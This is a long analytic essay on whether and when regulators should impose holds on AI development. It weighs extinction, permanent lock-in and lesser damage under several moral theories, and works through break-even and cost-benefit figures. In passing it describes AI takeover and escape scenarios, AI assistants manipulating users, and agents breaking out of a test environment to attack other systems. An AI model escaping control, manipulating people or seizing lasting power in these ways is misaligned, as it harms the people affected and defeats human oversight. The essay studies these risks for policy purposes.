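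The dispute may matter less for AI oversight than it seems. If a developer lost control of its model and this caused a violent extinction, almost all of the people killed would not have agreed to die. Finneron-Burns's account condemns such an extinction for that reason, without relying on claims about future people. The account would not condemn a slow and entirely voluntary extinction in which people chose to have fewer children, but regulators are unlikely to order a six-month hold on an AI model to prevent that.

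### Humanity's own value

Frick thinks we also have a reason to keep humanity going that does not depend on the number of happy lives. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. As Fanciullo explains, Frick compares humanity with great works of art, cultures and natural wonders. A person who properly appreciates such a thing is disposed to ensure that it survives, and Frick thinks the same is true of humanity. This explains why someone might accept the asymmetry but still regard a childless world as a terrible loss. Frick's view also requires much less than the total view, since preserving humanity does not require creating as many people as possible.

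Frick's reason applies clearly to extinction, but it helps less in judging how the survivors live. If an AI system kept a few million comfortable people in a protected territory and made every important decision for them, humanity would still exist. Frick's account could also explain why their loss of control matters, but only if he added that humanity's value lies in people's ability to think and choose.

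The meaning of "humanity" also matters if AI systems replace people. Torres notes that Bostrom once used the word for intelligent life that originated on Earth, while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include descendants of comparable moral status even if they are not biological. On either definition, a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction, although on the Greaves and MacAskill definition the superintelligence would need moral status like ours. Torres compares that outcome to genocide rather than the murder of all humanity. A law to prevent "human extinction" would therefore need to define the phrase, because the legislators who voted for it might be trying to prevent different events.

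### Why the living need successors

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, looks for a reason in what people already care about. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death, not life after death, which he rejects. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan and an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

Scheffler expects that most people would be profoundly dismayed by this, even though they would not be there to see it. He thinks few would first add up the happiness and suffering that the asteroid would prevent. In his view, their dismay shows that valuing something, whether a friendship, a city or a way of making music, partly means wanting it to last. The asteroid would destroy at once everything that people value.

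The news would also affect how they lived in the meantime. Scheffler gives the example of cancer research, where a cure may take several generations to find and would mostly benefit patients in later decades. Without those patients, a researcher might reasonably wonder why she should continue. The same applies to reforming institutions, protecting the environment or building new infrastructure. Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship, whose audiences would not disappear immediately.

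The dismay might simply come from picturing one's children and friends dying violently. Scheffler therefore considers a second scenario, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but humanity becomes infertile. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the novel's ageing population as losing interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex and nature. Scheffler takes this as a plausible picture of how much people's lives depend on assuming that others will live after them. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* quotes his conclusion that future people "already matter so much to us".

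A novel cannot show how people would really react, and Scheffler admits that his predictions about the asteroid are conjectures nobody can verify. He also limits his claims to people who share the attitudes he describes, initially those who do not expect to survive their own deaths. People might adapt by choosing projects that produce results sooner, such as caring for the last generation, and find those meaningful enough. Even so, many existing projects would probably lose much of their point.

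This gives living people a reason to protect their successors, based on the attachments living people have. It is not a duty to the successors, and a person without those attachments would not share it. Still, calling it selfish would be a serious mistake, because the cancer researcher wants a cure in order to help other people, and she cannot get what she wants unless those people exist.

### Later people under permanent rule

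Under lock-in, there would still be people who could complain. A woman born in 2200 under a permanent regime could object that earlier people left her no way to change how she lives. She may be unable to claim that they made her worse off, but her complaint does not require that claim on a threshold account or on Rawls's view of just institutions.

Every generation restricts later ones to some extent by leaving them constitutions, debts, borders and languages they never chose. Later generations can usually amend a constitution or repay a debt, even if it takes a long struggle, but lock-in removes the means of change. A cruel dictatorship that falls after thirty years may hurt each of its subjects more than a mild permanent one would, but the permanent one wrongs every new generation, and nobody can end it.

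The question is harder if the AI governs well. Suppose an AI system ended war and poverty and governed more competently than any elected politician, but nobody could ever replace it. A supporter of the total view might welcome this, and so might a threshold theorist who counted only food and safety. Anyone who objects has to think that self-government matters apart from its results, or that nobody should be trusted to get the results right forever. History supports the second objection. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, they might have preserved slavery, and many of them would have been confident that they were right.

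People might also stop objecting because of the regime's influence. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI assistants steadily pressure their users, adjusting to each person's responses, and citizens censor themselves because they suspect that someone is watching. People who grew up this way might say they were content. But manipulation would make their contentment poor evidence that nobody had wronged them, just as it would make a decision to stop having children involuntary.

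Who is to blame also depends on whether people or an AI system hold the power. If people hold it, each ruler who refuses to give it up wrongs the subjects alive at the time and shares the blame with whoever founded the regime. If an AI system holds it, there may be no later person to blame. Blame would then fall mainly on those who built the system and the officials who failed to stop them, so their duty to be careful is especially heavy.

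### Damage that people could still repair

A damaged or poorer world is harder to judge because the category includes very different outcomes. AI might help someone release a pathogen that circulates for centuries, or it might leave the economy a little smaller than it would have been. On a threshold account, releasing the pathogen could wrong later people, but leaving them a smaller economy would not as long as everyone still had enough.

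Later people can also repair some of the damage. That weakens their complaint when the repair is easy, but they may fairly object if earlier people enjoyed the benefits of AI and left them a ruinous burden. If catastrophe came gradually, each generation might inherit more damage and less ability to deal with it. By the time the damage became permanent, the distinction between a poorer world and lock-in would matter little in practice.

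The theories give different reasons for preventing each outcome:

| Theory | Extinction | Permanent loss of self-government | Damaged or poorer world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Good lives never happen, though this wrongs nobody unborn | Bad only if it lowers total well-being | Bad to the extent that it lowers total well-being |
| Asymmetry, with a comparative test of harm | Wrongs whoever it kills | Wrongs the living, and later people whose birth did not depend on the policy | Wrongs the same people, if it makes them worse off |
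| Threshold account of harm | Wrongs whoever it kills | Duty to future people, if the minimum includes political freedom | Duty to future people, if they fall below the minimum |
| Rawls's just institutions | No successors to receive the institutions | Duty to future people | Duty to future people, if the damage ruins the institutions |
| Contractualism | Finneron-Burns: wrongs people who suffer or die | Kumar: duty to future people | Kumar: duty to future people |
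| Frick's final value | Humanity's own value | Little reason, unless that value includes self-government | Little reason, unless survival is at risk |
| Scheffler's successors | Living people's projects and attachments | Political reform loses its point, but other projects may continue | Most projects can continue |

A duty to future people is therefore strongest against lock-in and against damage that leaves them below a decent minimum. It is weakest against extinction, at least if extinction comes soon, because people who are never born may have no complaint. Extinction is still usually by far the worst outcome on the total view, and the other accounts and most versions of pro-extinctionism also give strong reasons to prevent AI from killing everyone alive. But the reasons do not come mainly from what the living owe to people who would otherwise have been born.

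This affects what a regulator should look for when using a six-month hold. An ability to break into well-defended computer systems is a sensible trigger if the worry is a model that escapes control and kills people. That trigger would be less useful against a small group that wanted to rule permanently, because the group's ideal model would be secure, reliable and completely obedient. To protect later generations from such a group, the regulator would also have to examine who could give the model orders and whether anyone else could stop them.

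## Does the case for oversight depend on counting future people?

Whatever they owe to future generations, people alive today have their own reason to want oversight, because an AI catastrophe that ended humanity would kill them. But people are also dying of diseases that AI might help to cure, so holding AI back could lead to deaths too. Both the deaths from a catastrophe and the deaths from delay can be estimated without counting future people.

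### A break-even point for the six-month hold

Suppose a regulator imposes a six-month hold and the developer spends the time making its model safer. The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured how far the hold would reduce the risk of extinction or how many deaths the delayed AI would have prevented, which are the two figures that matter most.

If the hold cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, given a world population of 8.2 billion (0.001 × 8.2 billion). This is an average over a 99.9% chance that the hold saves nobody and a 0.1% chance that it saves everybody.

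The other side of the calculation is the delay cost, meaning the benefits that people lose because an AI system arrives later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 31 million in six months. Suppose that the AI would eventually prevent one death in ten. If the hold pushes all its benefits back by six months, about 3.1 million people die who would otherwise have lived longer. The hold breaks even when the two sides are equal:

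3.1 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00038, or about 0.04 percentage points

A reduction of roughly one in 2,600 would therefore be enough. The population figure hardly matters, since 9 billion people would give 0.034 points.

Adding ten future generations, each as large as the present one, raises the number of lives at stake to 90.2 billion and divides the break-even point by eleven. This assumes that their lives count as lost if humanity dies out, which some of the theories in the previous section would deny, and that the delay does not harm later generations. If each later generation also lost 3.1 million lives to the delay, the losses on both sides would grow elevenfold and the break-even point would return to its original value. Someone born in 2150 probably won't be much affected by a medicine that arrived six months late a century earlier, so the lower break-even point seems closer to the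 truth.

| Who counts | Deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to delay | Lives at stake | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | 1% | 0.31 million | 8.2 billion | 0.004 points |
| Living people | 10% | 3.1 million | 8.2 billion | 0.04 points |
| Living people | All | 31 million | 8.2 billion | 0.38 points |
| Living people and ten generations, with no delay cost to the latter | 10% | 3.1 million | 90.2 billion | 0.003 points |
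| Living people and ten generations, with equal delay costs | 10% | 34.1 million | 90.2 billion | 0.04 points |

Changing the assumption about AI's medical benefits can change the answer a hundredfold, far more than counting ten extra generations can. If AI would prevent 10 per cent of deaths, counting those generations affects whether the hold is justified only when it cuts extinction risk by between 0.003 and 0.04 percentage points. A larger cut would justify the hold for the sake of living people alone, and a smaller one would not justify it even with the extra generations counted.

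Whether a real hold would be justified depends mostly on how dangerous AI is. If we count only living people and estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent, a six-month hold would be justified if it removed about 1/260 of that risk. A ten-year slowdown, which would lead to 62 million deaths, would be justified if it removed about a thirteenth. If we estimate the risk at 0.01 per cent, the six-month hold would not be justified for living people even if it removed all of the risk. If we also counted ten more generations, it would have to remove about a third.

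A hold could also increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead. It would then fail on every row of the table, and counting future generations would make it look worse.

The calculation treats every death alike, although most people who die in a given six months are old and extinction would also kill children. Counting years of life instead would favour the hold if new medicines gave an old patient another decade. It would make much less difference if they gave her another thousand years, a possibility Bostrom takes seriously.

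### What governments already pay to save lives

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* takes the method US agencies usually use to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death, and applies it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Agencies study what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. From this they estimate the value of a statistical life, the amount a large group would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

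Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Assuming the risks are independent and constant over time, they get a combined risk of about 17 per cent for the century and 1.85 per cent for the coming decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

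Shulman and Thornley propose a programme of biosecurity, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. If it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 per cent. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the cost. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

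The figure of 0.1 points is their own judgement. They defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit the evidence about ours and suggesting that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is plausible, but no one can check it. They are also generous in using Ord's estimate for AI, which covers every existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of control that might kill far fewer than 5 billion people. The case for the whole programme could still hold with a much lower estimate for AI, since Ord's other two figures still give about 8 per cent for the century.

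The AI part of the programme would cost at most $10 billion and consists of research on safety and governance. It does not include ordering developers to stop. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of better consumer goods and cures for diseases. Their argument directly supports funding the people who test AI models, but someone would have to do the same cost-benefit calculation for an order to stop before the argument could support one.

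Their method can at least put a developer's financial losses on the same scale as lives. At the department's lowest value per life, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $2.3 trillion to Americans before discounting (0.001 × 330 million × $7 million). Losses from idle computers and forgone profits would be small by comparison. If the cut were only 0.001 percentage points, it would be worth about $23 billion, and the same losses could outweigh it.

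### The case for not waiting

Bostrom makes the strongest argument that delay would lead to deaths, and he considers only people alive today. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. He argues that humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient will die without the operation. The surgeon may become more skilful if the patient waits, but the patient may not live that long.

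In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and average remaining life rises to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if:

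(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If success raised average remaining life only to 60 years, the same formula would give a limit of about 33 per cent.

People care about more than life expectancy when they gamble with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he accounts for this by giving extra years less value the longer a life already is, the best waiting times become somewhat longer.

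A regulator considering a six-month hold is deciding whether to delay a launch, not whether to forbid it forever. Bostrom's later models calculate how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. In these models, launching at once is usually best if the initial risk is low. If the risk is higher, waiting is better, but typically for less than ten years, because people keep dying in the meantime. The longest waits come when safety improves fairly slowly, since rapid progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and waiting achieves little when there is almost no progress.

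These models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They give everyone the same constant chance of dying before superintelligence arrives, which is 2.5 per cent a year if people have 40 years left on average. But with 170,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people, the actual rate is about 0.76 per cent a year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, even if superintelligence would prevent every death, a six-month delay breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by about 0.38 percentage points. Anyone who thinks AI is seriously dangerous could easily believe that six months of careful work would achieve that.

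In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers could test the actual system during that pause, whereas an earlier pause would limit them to weaker models that might behave differently. A regulator who sets a low trigger to allow for surprises could therefore use up the six months before the most informative tests are possible, and would then need a second hold later. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

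Living people have conflicting interests that an average doesn't show. Those who are old, ill or very poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it goes wrong, while healthy young people can more easily wait. Bostrom argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off has reason to favour launching sooner. Opponents of the hold can therefore say that it protects comfortable people and harms dying ones. Its supporters can reply that the dying would also have wanted a say about a risk to their children and grandchildren, whose survival isn't counted in a sum of the dying people's own remaining years.

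A critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that calculations like the paper's assume away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote them in support of acceleration anyway. The defence there was that a view limited to existing people may be part of a sensible ethics without being all of it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In his introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set that aside.

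That missing analysis would probably recommend longer waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent from advanced AI, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. Executives who hope to benefit from life-extending medicine themselves might therefore want to launch earlier than is good for everyone else. This is a reason not to leave the timing entirely to developers, even if they are honest about the risk.

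### Growth and the value of staying alive

AI could also make people richer, and economists have tried to weigh this against the risk of extinction. The result depends largely on how quickly extra money loses its value. A second car usually adds less to a person's life than the first did, but another healthy year stays valuable. Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007), as summarised by Bostrom, find that this is why societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer. Jones later argued that it can be right to restrain growth, or to redirect research towards safety and saving lives.

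In a 2024 model by Jones, which Bostrom also summarises, a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, even great wealth adds little to an already comfortable life, so the planner should switch the system off early. The planner can tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years of life.

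A regulator could therefore judge requests for exemption from the hold by the kind of benefit the developer claims. A developer that argues its model will raise national income has a fairly weak case in a rich country and a somewhat better one where many people are poor. It has a stronger case if the model is likely to save lives soon. But Bostrom doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

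### The longtermist argument

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes essays by supporters and critics of longtermism. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version, which holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

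The best-known argument for oversight assumes, as the total view does, that more good lives make a better future. Future people could vastly outnumber the living and would probably have good lives, so even a very small reduction in extinction risk could outweigh large benefits to people alive today.

Counting future people greatly lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a delay. On Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, the six-month hold would break even if it cut extinction risk by about six in a billion. A hundred-year halt would lead to 620 million more deaths if AI would have prevented one death in ten, but it would break even if it cut extinction risk by about one in 800,000.

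Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument demands too much. A government that followed it consistently would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Voters would remove such a government. A longtermist can reply that she accepts limits on what a state may demand, just as someone who values foreigners' lives equally need not want her country to impoverish itself for them. This seems right as a defence of longtermism, but it leaves her without a way to decide how much risk reduction would justify a given cost, whereas cost-benefit analysis at least provides one.

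Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to the far future, because both would adopt the best measures and each further measure reduces risk by less. They imagine a pathogen with a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which makes the total risk 1 per cent. Safer research that halved the first chance would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. But if an early-warning system had already halved the second chance, the same research would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

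That argument works better for research budgets than for restrictions on AI. A government can buy the cheapest safety measures first and stop when the next one costs too much. A halt may achieve little unless it lasts for years and covers every leading developer. If so, its first six months would be the least useful. Longtermists and ordinary economists could therefore disagree sharply about a long halt even after governments had adopted every cheap measure.

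An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still take account of future generations by including what living people would pay to protect them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges, where a few survivors of a catastrophe could live and later rebuild civilisation. They cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Because the answers changed so much with the wording, they are weak evidence of what people would actually pay.

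### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Longtermists often support their case with high estimates of existential risk, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high estimates can weaken it. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

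1. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v, plus a (1 − r) chance of another v in the next century, a (1 − r)² chance in the one after, and so on. The total is v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.
2. The action lowers this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r, so it raises the chance of getting through by fr.
3. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whatever the size of r. If r is 20 per cent, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the expected future is worth only five centuries. If r is 2 per cent, halving it adds one point, but the expected future is worth fifty centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century, however long humanity might have lasted.

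Thorstad's result doesn't make the hold worthless, because a century of human life is still worth a great deal. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect about four more centuries after this one, or roughly thirteen generations of thirty years. That is close to the ten generations in the break-even calculation. For people who expect high risk to continue, a modest number of future generations is therefore a more appropriate assumption than 500 trillion people.

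The later *High risk, low reward* tests whether more generous assumptions would restore the enormous values. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the value of the action rises to fv/r, where f is the fraction of this century's risk removed, v is the value of the present century and r is the risk per century. At a risk of 20 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. If an action could somehow reduce the risk by a tenth in every century, it would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

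Assuming that the risk will eventually fall does bring them back. Many people who think that existential risk is high also think that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end once people learn to manage their new technologies. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries, according to the paper's formula and table (a sentence in the draft gives 160). If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, it is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the value falls to three centuries even with a later risk of 0.01 per cent, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to become safe.

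*High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, she should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. He sees no sign that people will become wise enough to cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk down, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people worried about extinction fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks combined at only one in ten thousand this century. A small colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that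 had conquered the Earth.

The paper leaves open whether AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is the most important omission for AI policy, because that possibility could support either side. If a well-designed superintelligence would make humanity safe for millions of years, a hold that helped get its design right would be enormously valuable. But a hold would also prolong the time of perils, during which people might die in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. And a single authority that nobody could remove would be the lock-in that many supporters of oversight want to prevent, even if it kept people safe.

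### Small chances of a very long future

Defenders of longtermism reply that they need only a reasonable chance that the danger will end, because the value of a long and safe future would make up most of the expected value. Suppose the risk falls to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries. On Thorstad's formula, removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gave this scenario only a 1 per cent chance would still value the reduction at about 160 centuries.

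Risks that low do occur in nature. The nautilus and its close relatives have survived for about 500 million years. Their record shows that a lineage can survive natural hazards for a very long time, but it is weak evidence about the risks that people create for themselves, such as those from weapons and AI systems. Another reply is that even a fairly short-lived civilisation might contain huge numbers of happy digital minds, which could increase v enormously. That depends on whether such minds are possible and whether anyone would choose to create so many.

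These replies succeed against anyone who claims to know that the future will be short. Thorstad has shown that astronomical value depends on a particular hope about later centuries, but not that the hope has no chance of coming true. But the replies make almost all of the value depend on an unlikely scenario, and anyone can always offset a lower probability by imagining a still larger future. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of vast benefits override everything else. Few people would give their savings to a stranger who promised an unimaginable reward, even if they couldn't prove he was lying.

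Whether the six-month hold is fanatical depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A cut of 0.04 percentage points is about three times an average American's chance of dying on the road in a given year, and governments regulate cars without appealing to the far future. But nobody could tell a cut of six in a billion from zero, and it would seem worth six months of delay only if we assumed 500 trillion future lives.

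Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can predict the long-term effects of a policy, a problem known as cluelessness. A hold might give safety researchers time they need, or it might help a reckless competitor. It might establish a habit of caution that lasts for generations, or give a government emergency powers that it later abuses. Each of these effects has a plausible argument behind it, and nobody knows how to weigh one against another over a thousand years. Purely random effects don't pose the same difficulty, since they are as likely to be good as bad.

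Extinction is easier to reason about than most long-term effects because it is permanent. If a regulator knew that a six-month hold would prevent extinction in 2030, she would not need a forecast for the year 3000 to know that more people would be alive then. But she would still need to know that the hold reduced the risk. If she is unsure whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely, counting trillions of future people raises the stakes but doesn't help her decide what to do. She would learn more by finding out what a particular developer plans to do with the six months and what its rivals would do meanwhile.

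### Harms in the present

The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch objects that concern for the far future draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Its *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* accepts that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, but argues that once someone multiplies even a small chance of extinction by a nearly unlimited number of future lives, no discriminatory decision or abuse of workers can ever seem as important.

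AlgorithmWatch also considers the precision false. People can estimate the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but a probability of extinction from AI is only a personal judgement, and averaging many experts' answers does not make it an observed frequency. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their estimates for AI are the most speculative of the three they use, but reply that an estimate need not be accurate as long as the true risk exceeds some low value. That helps when a programme would pass on almost any plausible figure. For the six-month hold, however, people's risk estimates differ by far more than the gap between a figure that passes and one that fails.

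A further objection is that, on many moral views, it is wrong to violate one person's basic rights even to benefit many others, so that person's claim cannot simply be added into a sum. AlgorithmWatch directs this objection at longtermism, but it applies equally to a cost-benefit analysis limited to the living, and to a table that sets deaths from delay against deaths from extinction. Someone who takes rights seriously would also ask whether a developer may impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. Depending on the answer, a hold might be justified even if it failed the break-even test, or ruled out even if it passed.

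The claim that long-term concerns crowd out present ones is partly empirical, and the evidence for it is limited. AlgorithmWatch reports that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that people from the same movement have worked for senators who shape AI policy. This shows that the movement has influence, but not that the money and attention would otherwise have gone to victims of discrimination. The suspicion about companies' motives is harder to dismiss. A developer can talk about extinction in the distant future with little effect on its profits, whereas a law against manipulating users could hurt its business next year.

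AlgorithmWatch also argues that present harms can lead to long-term ones. Violations of rights may weaken democracies, which may then be unable to cooperate against a later catastrophe. This resembles Kasirzadeh's gradual route to collapse, and longtermists have as much reason as anyone to take it seriously. They may neglect it because a sudden disaster is easier to model.

How much concern for people today conflicts with concern for future people depends on the kind of oversight. A rule requiring developers to report when their agents break into other companies' systems would help the victims and warn regulators about a loss of control. Auditors could check for discrimination and dangerous abilities during the same visit, although each check would require different expertise. A long halt justified only by benefits to people in the distant future would be much harder to reconcile with present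 needs.

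## When may governments act before harm from AI is proven?

A regulator can't calculate whether the six-month hold is justified without knowing how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, and she may have to decide before anyone knows. Governments have faced the same problem with chemicals, crops and power stations, and many have adopted some version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the principle's appeal partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

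### Harm, evidence and response

Any version of the precautionary principle must specify how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what governments should then do. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The rule excludes only that reason for delay, so a minister who applied it to AI could still reject a six-month hold because it would cost too much or because she found the danger far-fetched.

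About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under it, governments should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. For frontier AI that comes close to licensing, since a developer would have to show that its model was safe enough before training it. How restrictive this would be depends on the standard of safety. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do anything catastrophic, so a regulator who demanded that proof would in effect ban every new model.

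Some philosophers treat precaution as a rule about what to believe, under which regulators should give more weight to signs of danger than to signs of safety. Critics reply that regulators who always discount signs of safety will end up with inaccurate beliefs. It seems better for regulators to keep their beliefs accurate and require less evidence before acting. A doctor can order a scan because of a 5 per cent chance of a tumour without believing that the patient has one.

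There must still be some lower limit, or anyone could stop a project by imagining a disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster thinks a doom scenario must be at least minimally plausible to warrant precautions, a condition that another philosopher, Henry Shue, calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". David Resnik adds that an unlikely threat can still be plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or an analogy. The break-in at Hugging Face is a precedent for agents that get out of a test environment and attack other people's systems, but there is no precedent for agents that then hold on to power.

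### Avoiding the worst outcome

The most cautious version of the principle uses maximin, a rule that tells people who cannot assign probabilities to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example. If you choose the first option, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose the second, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely you are to be shot, it is sensible to choose the second.

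As a general rule, though, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which gives up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one. Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from Rawls, adds a fourth, and defends maximin only where they all hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
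2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Extinction and lock-in are unacceptable on almost any view, and nobody has reliable probabilities for them. The second condition, that people care little about the gains they would forgo, is the hardest to meet. A dying patient who might be saved by an AI-designed drug cares a great deal about those gains. A short hold comes closer to meeting the condition than a ban does, because it only postpones the gains, but the patient may die before the hold ends.

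The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses AI as one example of Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Milton Friedman denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic and strangers, even though the dogs may have no idea of the real odds.

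Sunstein accepts that this kind of uncertainty exists, but he sees serious problems with maximin if eliminating the worst case would impose high costs and risks, eliminate large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. A hold on AI training, for example, could leave expensive computers idle, delay a cure that nobody can yet foresee, or give the lead to a developer with worse safeguards. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many others that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it followed maximin, the society could spend everything on the first potential catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain.

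He does not reject the rule entirely. He thinks it makes most sense when following it avoids a much worse outcome and gives up little. When waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he supports strong protective measures against a possible catastrophe, including one from AI, and accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

Strictly applied, maximin gives little support to a six-month hold. The model may be just as dangerous when training resumes, so the worst outcome with a hold is that AI kills everyone six months later than it would have otherwise. That is hardly better than the worst outcome without a hold. Maximin could favour a permanent worldwide ban, at least if nobody could evade it. But supporters of a temporary hold have to argue that it makes the worst outcome less likely, and probabilities play no part in maximin.

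Other rules take lost benefits more seriously. Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning how much worse off she could be than if she had chosen differently. Suppose that releasing a model will either gain 100 or lose 1,000, and refusing it gains nothing. The most she could regret is 1,000 if she releases it and 100 if she refuses, so she should refuse. If the possible gain were 2,000, minimax regret would favour release, whereas maximin would still favour refusal. The legal scholar Noam Kolt prefers ordinary cost-benefit analysis with greater weight on the worst outcomes. This seems a reasonable compromise, but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about how much weight to add.

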